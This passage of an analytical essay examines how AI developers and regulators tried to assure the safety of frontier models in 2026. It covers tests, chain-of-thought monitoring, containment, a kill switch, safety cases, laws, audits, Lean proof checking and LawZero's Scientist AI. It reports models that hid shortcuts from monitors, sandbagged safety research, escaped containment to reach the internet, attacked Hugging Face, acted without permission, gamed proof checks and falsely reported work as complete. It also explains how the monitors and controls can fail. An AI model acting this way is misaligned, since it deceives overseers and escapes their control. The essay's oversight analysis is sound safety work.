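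The 2025 framework applied these levels to biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, but not to several abilities that matter more for subjugation. OpenAI was still developing tests for whether a model could act alone for long periods, copy itself, underperform on purpose or undermine safeguards. It dealt with persuasion separately, mainly through rules on how models behave and how people may use them.

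Behavioural tests can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI must have given something up by cancelling the model, so the decision is better evidence than a promise would be.

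The tests have also missed serious faults. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the hacking incidents. It has since added a test modelled on those incidents, a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks encountered kinds of failure that the existing tests had not covered. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access.

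Both companies improved their tests after something went wrong. This works well for faults that are frequent and cause little damage the first time. It is much less reassuring about a takeover, since people might not be able to improve the tests afterwards.

Companies publish much of this evidence in risk reports. An early one, Anthropic (2025), is about the risk of sabotage by the company's own models. Anthropic based the argument on Claude Opus 4 and left out most evidence from after that model's release, so that the analysis could also cover later, similar models. The wider scope is convenient, but the omission matters because evidence from real use exposed the long-task model's faults in 2026.

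By 2026 the reports had grown very long. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page report in August when it argued that it did not need to pause. The next month Anthropic published its harsher assessment of the hacking incidents.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole at Google, although AI has automated some parts of it. Readers have to take most of that on trust, despite the report's length. Zvi also complains that the report compares Argon with whichever older model makes it look better. He thinks such broad assessments work if a company has a strong safety culture but fail completely if it is only pretending to have one.

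### Reading the model's reasoning

A test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Inspecting what happens inside a model while it works could, in principle, reveal a harmful goal before the model acts on it.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in a network do. One method traces which internal features led to an answer, but in 2025 it could explain the answers to only a minority of the prompts they tried. Researchers can use this work to find particular faults, but they cannot yet use it to certify that a model has no harmful aims.

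Written reasoning is much easier to read, and an agent that plans to cheat often writes the plan down. According to Zvi, Google considers reading this text one of its most effective safeguards. Developers also have other AI models monitor what their agents write and do.

Reading a model's reasoning is a useful safeguard only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning may only teach it to stop mentioning them.

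*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google's own work. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage of Google's report that Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

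If those signs are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, because

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.

From the model's reasoning alone, cheating would have appeared to fall by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

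Google says it avoids training against its monitors for this reason, and urges other companies to do the same. Even without such training, a model's written reasoning isn't fully reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August 2026 that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web. Zvi reports that Argon can often keep its reasoning uninformative when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. That drop in performance offers some protection, since the most dangerous plans would presumably be hard tasks.

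Developers might also give up readable reasoning if models worked faster or better by passing numbers to themselves instead of words. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, who said a proposal to avoid this was one of the most important things the industry could do. A company that kept readable reasoning while its rivals dropped it might fall behind, so keeping this safeguard probably requires an agreement among companies. OpenAI has said it agrees, but the companies have not made a binding commitment.

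### Containment and the power to stop

Opportunity is the one factor developers can reduce without understanding the model. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has layered its protections so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and cuts the whole group of computers off from outside networks. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations in October, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

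OpenAI's first fixes after July failed. On 20 September a research model in training got through a gap in the restrictions and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the disclosure.

OpenAI checks the new barriers by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. The test is sensible, but it depends on the models doing their best, and GPT-6 Astra did noticeably worse work when OpenAI described a task as safety research. A barrier that resists today's strongest model may also fail against the next one.

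OpenAI's strictest containment covers only training and testing. Once staff start using a model for their own work, they can give it wider internet access and access to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on controls around it. An AI research system is most useful with this access, so containment is loosest at about the point where the system could start to influence its successor.

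A developer also needs to be able to stop a system that misbehaves. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the service OpenAI uses for this. Every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission from Control Room. If staff or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software rejects the request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores each permission briefly instead of contacting Control Room every time. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it is working again.

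The design doesn't depend on the cooperation of the model or the program that called it. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when somebody or something decides to intervene. It adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system.

The July attack suggests how much the decision matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. At that rate, agents would take about three more actions in 35 seconds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is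 false before the process stops. The agents would take about 150 actions in that time. But in July, at least a week passed between the agents' first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had carried out the attack, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster switch.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to explain why the tests a model has passed are sufficient, not just list them. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

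The four claims that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, will assess at OpenAI show how such an argument works. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them:

1. Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
2. Strong tests do not get them to do so.
3. They have not tried to do so during use inside the company.
4. If they did, their reasoning would give them away.

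The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if nobody could have detected an attempt. When the argument is written out, outsiders can see this dependence and challenge the weakest claim.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such documents an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Aircraft engineers know from long use how often a pump or sensor fails, and can combine the figures. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By comparison, suppose a model completes 1,000 long research jobs without serious misbehaviour. Since

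0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

its developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3% per job. Even that assumes that future jobs resemble past ones and that the next model behaves like this one. OpenAI's own explanation of the difficulty is that new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

An approved safety case is currently more like a good internal memo than an aircraft certificate. It's still an improvement, because someone has to write down the reasons for running a system before it runs.

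### Pauses and delays

Companies have also paused or delayed some of their work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training again in September. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

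Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks. One likely reason is that Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime.

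Both may be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that postpones the danger only slightly. The delay is still useful if Anthropic uses it to find and fix a serious fault before training the model. But 2 or 3 days gives the rest of society almost no time to prepare.

Nobody outside the company can easily check the delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The article concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore fairly likely to be real.

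Companies say these steps are modest because of competition. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole field down if necessary. The letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei argues that a leading company can instead spread good practices, because rivals copy whatever attracts recruits. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in front also makes its rivals race. Amodei now wants laws that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless safety improves to match.

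### What the law requires

No American state law described here goes that far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires openness. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

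New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law cuts the time for reporting serious incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers may have released several more generations of models by then.

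The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The European maximum is at least 3% of turnover for companies of any size, whereas New York's largest first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for larger companies.

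Much of the most advanced AI research takes place inside companies, on models that no customer has used, and the laws are weaker there. SB 53 is the clearest of them on internal use. It requires large developers to cover the risks of that use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. But each developer writes the framework it must follow. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and made a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is unclear whether it would qualify.

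In Europe the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption prevents the European Commission from acting on the tests in which the 2026 break-ins happened, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks that arise from developing them. That requirement would have little effect if development were wholly exempt. A model that a company used only for its own research, and never sold, would be harder to regulate under the Act, whose preamble excludes most purely internal uses. The Commission seems willing to test whether the Act applies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to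 open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal purposes, covers models under the AI Act. The separate Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach. It may go further than the law requires or define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI can revise it at any time.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit could also make public internal records that no reporting rule covers, though it may take years.

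### Who checks the developers

Until independent audits are compulsory, outside checks depend largely on the companies' permission. In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that its models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of help from AI. If correct, this finding bears strongly on whether AI systems will soon design their successors. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for most of the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

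Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's. Mother Jones contrasts this with the much stricter independence of bank examiners. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this work, so it has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, even if its staff are honest.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will inspect what happens inside models during training, though ITPro reports that its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

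Apollo has published its terms, which Zvi quotes. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions limit its findings.

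Under these terms, OpenAI can withhold facts but can't easily hide that it has done so, which is an improvement on a company's own report. According to Zvi, the terms still fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* says six leading companies signed it.

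The Decoder reports that, after serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. They would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain models without parts of that data, to find out which parts caused it. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days and no mandate to examine the training.

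OpenAI also has a supervisor within its own organisation, a nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's restructuring, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk. These powers are considerable, but the committee can use them only if employees tell it about problems.

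In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of the employees best placed to report problems. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and Jasmine Wang had helped organise support for slowing AI development. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety bodies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

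Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's secrets, which he denies.

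OpenAI gives a very different account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It says the breach of trust went beyond what their letter mentioned, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the evidence, saying that employment matters are generally private.

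Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, which counts against that. The dismissals damage trust whatever OpenAI's motives were, because an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs without a public explanation after working closely with outside investigators has a reason to say less to the next investigator.

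The law protects such employees only partly. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the responsible people at their company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR.

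## Assurance from how research systems are built

Most of the assurances that companies and laws offer depend on trusting the model, the company that tests it, or the outsiders whom the company gives access to it. Some ways of getting scientific help from AI require less trust. People can accept only results that a computer can check, keep the important decisions for themselves, or try to build a system that has no goals.

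### A proof that needs no trust in its author

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean eases a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, somebody first defines an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The proof then takes two even numbers, 2 × j and 2 × k, and shows that their sum is 2 × (j + k). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or an AI model trying to deceive everyone. Users don't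 have to rely on one copy of the kernel, because they can export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Roughly 400 did not. OpenAI has said that some of the results without Lean code could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that the three papers OpenAI withdrew belonged to a group with no Lean proofs.

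Lean checks the proof but not whether the statement means what people think it means. If somebody defines an even number as one that equals k for some whole number k, Lean will accept a proof that 7 is even. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) collects real cases. In one project, AI agents got 34 of 71 tasks past Lean with a shortcut in a definition. In another, auditors rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder but not the altered definition. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

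A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that even for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the most famous of these proofs, the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but Lean didn't check the argument in the paper.

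Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show why a system produced it or what else the system did along the way. Minsky's imaginary theorem-prover, which turns the planet into computers, could still submit a flawless proof. Claude Mythos Preview broke into a university's server for a calculation that may also have been correct.

A proof checker lets people use an AI system they distrust. They can run the system in a sandbox, take out the statement and the proof, and delete everything else. As long as nothing else gets out of the sandbox, any bad motive the system has matters much less, because anyone can check the proof. This is probably the strongest assurance available for any AI research system, but it covers only work whose whole value lies in the proof.

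### Why a laboratory has no equivalent

In biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes. The last of these is the deepest difference from mathematics. Suppose that one in 100 drugs proposed by an AI system works, and that a laboratory test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 candidates, the test will pass on average 0.8 good drugs and 4.95 bad ones. The chance that a drug works after passing is then

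0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4.95) ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. A proof that passes Lean is finished, whereas this drug has only earned another test.

Cheaper substitutes for experiments are of limited help. Tomašev and colleagues point out that records of past patients show which things occur together but don't by themselves establish causes. Simulations let researchers intervene, but they are often crude, and agents are good at exploiting a simulator's flaws to get a high score without solving the real problem. A simulator that can be exploited this way offers little assurance about an untrusted system.

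Scientists in other fields can use Lean to check the mathematical parts of their work. For example, researchers have used Lean to formalize the Langmuir theory of how gases stick to surfaces, stating its assumptions explicitly. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from those assumptions, but only an experiment can show whether a real surface satisfies them.

Only some results in AI research are easy to check. A computer can measure whether a new method makes training faster. But nobody can prove that the resulting model will behave well in untested situations, because nobody has a formal definition of good behaviour. Tests could confirm a real gain in speed and still miss a flaw that a misaligned system had planted in its successor.

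### Where people can keep the decision

When no program can determine whether a result is safe to use, people can still decide which questions to ask, which experiments to run and which results to release.

Research systems differ widely in how much people control the choice of problem. OpenAI's staff chose the problems for their model. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave teams of ordinary coding agents only a topic or a field, along with papers, computing tools and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. The agents chose the problems themselves. Within weeks they had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that reviewing it all would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

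One research group first built tools that had a person direct the research and check each result before the work moved on. When the group stopped intervening, its agents produced in a day results that the supervised tools had never produced. This is one group's experience, and the models were improving at the same time. But it shows why human decision points tend to disappear, since each one makes the agents wait.

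Waiting for human review matters much less in a laboratory. An hour of review adds a third to the time needed for a three-hour proof, but only 0.1% to an experiment that takes six weeks. Physical experiments are therefore a natural place for people to keep a veto. Zitnik proposes that AI systems keep comparing hypotheses with new results, and record which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

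Tomašev and colleagues would give AI agents more of that choice. In the economy they propose, agents and human researchers would negotiate and trade for scarce resources such as laboratory time, and agents would judge whether an experiment was worth its cost. Prices can prevent wasteful experiments but not cheap, dangerous ones. The proposal also calls for safeguards against malicious use. Such a market would need someone with the power to block a trade that both sides wanted.

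Decisions about release have so far mostly concerned correctness and credit. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports. They accepted it in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). An advisory group of mathematicians had meanwhile urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

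Prompt publication makes sense for a theorem, because outsiders can't find errors in a proof they can't see, but it would be disastrous for a nerve agent recipe. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that scientific reviewers judge whether a result is correct, new and useful, but not whether anyone should release it. They cite a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands, including known nerve agents, and checking those results for correctness would only have made them more dangerous.

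### Control without keeping up

Gusev and Bernal Neira nevertheless argue that people can stay in control of research they can no longer follow. They say no chess player can follow a chess program, yet people still decide what those programs are used for. In their view, control requires reliable checks by machines and other agents, people who set the goals and can stop a run, enough experts to audit a sample of the results, and restrictions where a correct result could do harm.

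Simple arithmetic shows what the audits can do. Suppose agents accept 10,000 claims and experts check 300 of them at random. If the experts find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the claims are wrong, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That would be a good record by human standards. In psychology, large replication projects reproduced only 36% of the results they tested.

But if a misaligned system has deliberately planted a single flaw, the chance that the sample includes it is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%, and an expert would still have to recognise it. A random audit is therefore far better at catching carelessness, which tends to leave many errors, than sabotage, which may need only one.

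Agents could review every claim, but adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If each reviewer missed a tenth of all errors, two independent reviewers would let through one error in a hundred, while nine would let through one in a billion.

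The power to stop a run is useful only if people learn that something is wrong, and agents' own reports are a poor guide. A 2026 test ran ten models in Anthropic's Claude Code on complete scientific workflows. Three-quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. Those models are now out of date, but a person who approves work because of such a message has little control over it, and their signature doesn't show whether anyone read the work.

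The claim is therefore fairly strong for pure mathematics, where mistakes do little damage and Lean catches most of them. It is much weaker for AI research, where one hidden flaw in a model's training could affect all its successors. The chess comparison also fails there, because a chess program doesn't help decide how people build and test the next one.

Gusev and Bernal Neira would accept much of this. They want the degree of human involvement to depend on how much harm a result could do and whether people could undo it, and they admit that they don't know how to build restrictions that hold. When the stakes are high, they would have people wait to use a result until somebody understands it. This rule is sensible, but it still requires people to keep up with the AI systems in the fields where control matters most.

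### A scientist with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants to remove AI systems' motive to misbehave instead of guarding against misbehaviour. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a design called Scientist AI. If the design works, the system won't choose its answers for their effects, so the first premise of the argument from instrumental goals will be false of it.

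LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the core of the design, the Predictor, as something like a network of theories that people can query. A user enters a statement, such as "It will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030", and gets the probability that it is true. A language model instead estimates which words are likely to come next, so it may learn to repeat a popular falsehood.

Training begins with sorting the text. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. A film script in which a computer kills its crew to avoid being switched off would go in as a record that a screenwriter wrote it. The system would have to explain why somebody wrote it and would have no reason to imitate the computer. This would prevent stories about evil AI from influencing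 the system in the way they may have influenced Claude.

A second component, the Explainer, then proposes statements that, if true, would account for the records. Whenever somebody has made a claim, one of the proposals must be that the claim is true. The Predictor estimates how probable each explanation is, and the system averages over the explanations to get its answer.

Suppose three laboratories report that a drug works. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

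| Explanation | Probability before the reports | Chance of three positive reports | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 20% | 50% | 0.1000 |
| It doesn't, and each laboratory made its own mistake | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| It doesn't, but a sponsor put pressure on all three | 10% | 50% | 0.0500 |

The probability that the drug works is the product for that hypothesis divided by the total, 0.1000 ÷ 0.1507, or about 66%. A model that had only learned to imitate the reports would output the claim that the drug works.

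Finally, ordinary code that people can read determines whether to release the answer. It queries the Predictor for how much releasing the answer, rather than giving none, would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the code withholds it.

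### What LawZero has proved

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematical case for the design. It calls a Predictor honest if it aims at the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and data, whatever effect its answers may have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power.

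Their central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects its answers would have. Formally, if one swaps possible futures that are equivalent under the starting assumptions, training must treat the correspondingly altered Predictors in the same way. Reinforcement learning that rewards real-world results breaks this rule, as does choosing between versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release. Training may still teach the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers if it scores those forecasts only against a fixed set of data.

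A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. The harm might be that the system escapes human oversight, for example. Training involves chance, so it could produce many different Predictors, and Bengio and colleagues group those with similar training scores into bands. Their main theorem is

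P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the upper limit on that chance would be 100%, so the theorem would provide no assurance.

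The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that C exists. The result depends on the size of the two numbers, and nobody can calculate either directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 approved dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

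They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration relies heavily on independence. A single misunderstanding of how manipulation works could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the share might then be close to 1%. Part of their answer is that training must include plenty of questions about harm, so that such a broad error would worsen the Predictor's score. That is a good reason to expect training to correct the error, but it doesn't prove that R is small.

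The argument about C resembles the dispute over whether most possible AI systems would seek power. Belrose and Pope objected to counting possible systems because training doesn't pick networks at random, and their objection also applies when the counting leads to a reassuring conclusion. LawZero reasonably replies that training finds good predictors because it rewards good predictions, whereas nothing in LawZero's method would reward danger. C could still be large by accident if a feature that helped a network predict also made it dangerous.

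The plan also requires that nobody has chosen the data to steer the answers, and that even an ideal Predictor is safe enough behind the guardrail. The system must also sort its training text correctly. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting has to achieve but give no finished method. Reliably sorting a large part of everything people have written may be the hardest engineering problem in the plan.

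Researchers could test the argument by training many Predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

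### Would it stay harmless in use?

A forecast can change what it describes. Suppose a widely trusted Predictor gives a bank a 90% chance of failing this month. Depositors take out their money, and the bank probably fails. If the forecast had been 2%, the bank would probably have survived. Either forecast would be reasonable once people had read it, so the Predictor couldn't choose between them on accuracy alone, and a system with hidden goals could choose the one that served those goals.

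Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor isn't trying to make any particular forecast come true, because training never rewarded it for an outcome. The surrounding code would choose, using rules that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful result. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, but it gives whoever writes the rules some power over the bank.

A user can also easily turn a Predictor into an agent by listing possible actions, asking how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carrying out the most promising and repeating. If seizing more computers would make success more likely, an accurate Predictor will give that action a higher probability of success, and the loop will select it. The argument from instrumental goals then applies to the whole system, even though the Predictor itself has no goals.

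Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees don't rule out such uses. Their guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate whether each action is likely to cause harm, and block it if so. This would be a real improvement on current agents, because people could read the goal in the code and the Predictor would have no incentive to lie about harm. But it works only if whoever runs the system leaves the guardrail on and defines harm sensibly, and a dictator could define dissent as harm. LawZero says that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. Scientist AI would therefore offer little protection against people who used it to dominate others.

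A system without goals could help do science by proposing experiments for people to carry out. The Predictor could estimate what each experiment would reveal, people could choose one and run it, and the results could go into the data for the next round of training. Some critics might object that science requires action, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that it depends on intervening in the real world, which careful reading can't replace. In this arrangement, people would do the intervening. That would add almost no delay to a drug trial that lasts years, but it would slow AI research significantly, because an agent there can start another experiment as soon as the last one finishes.

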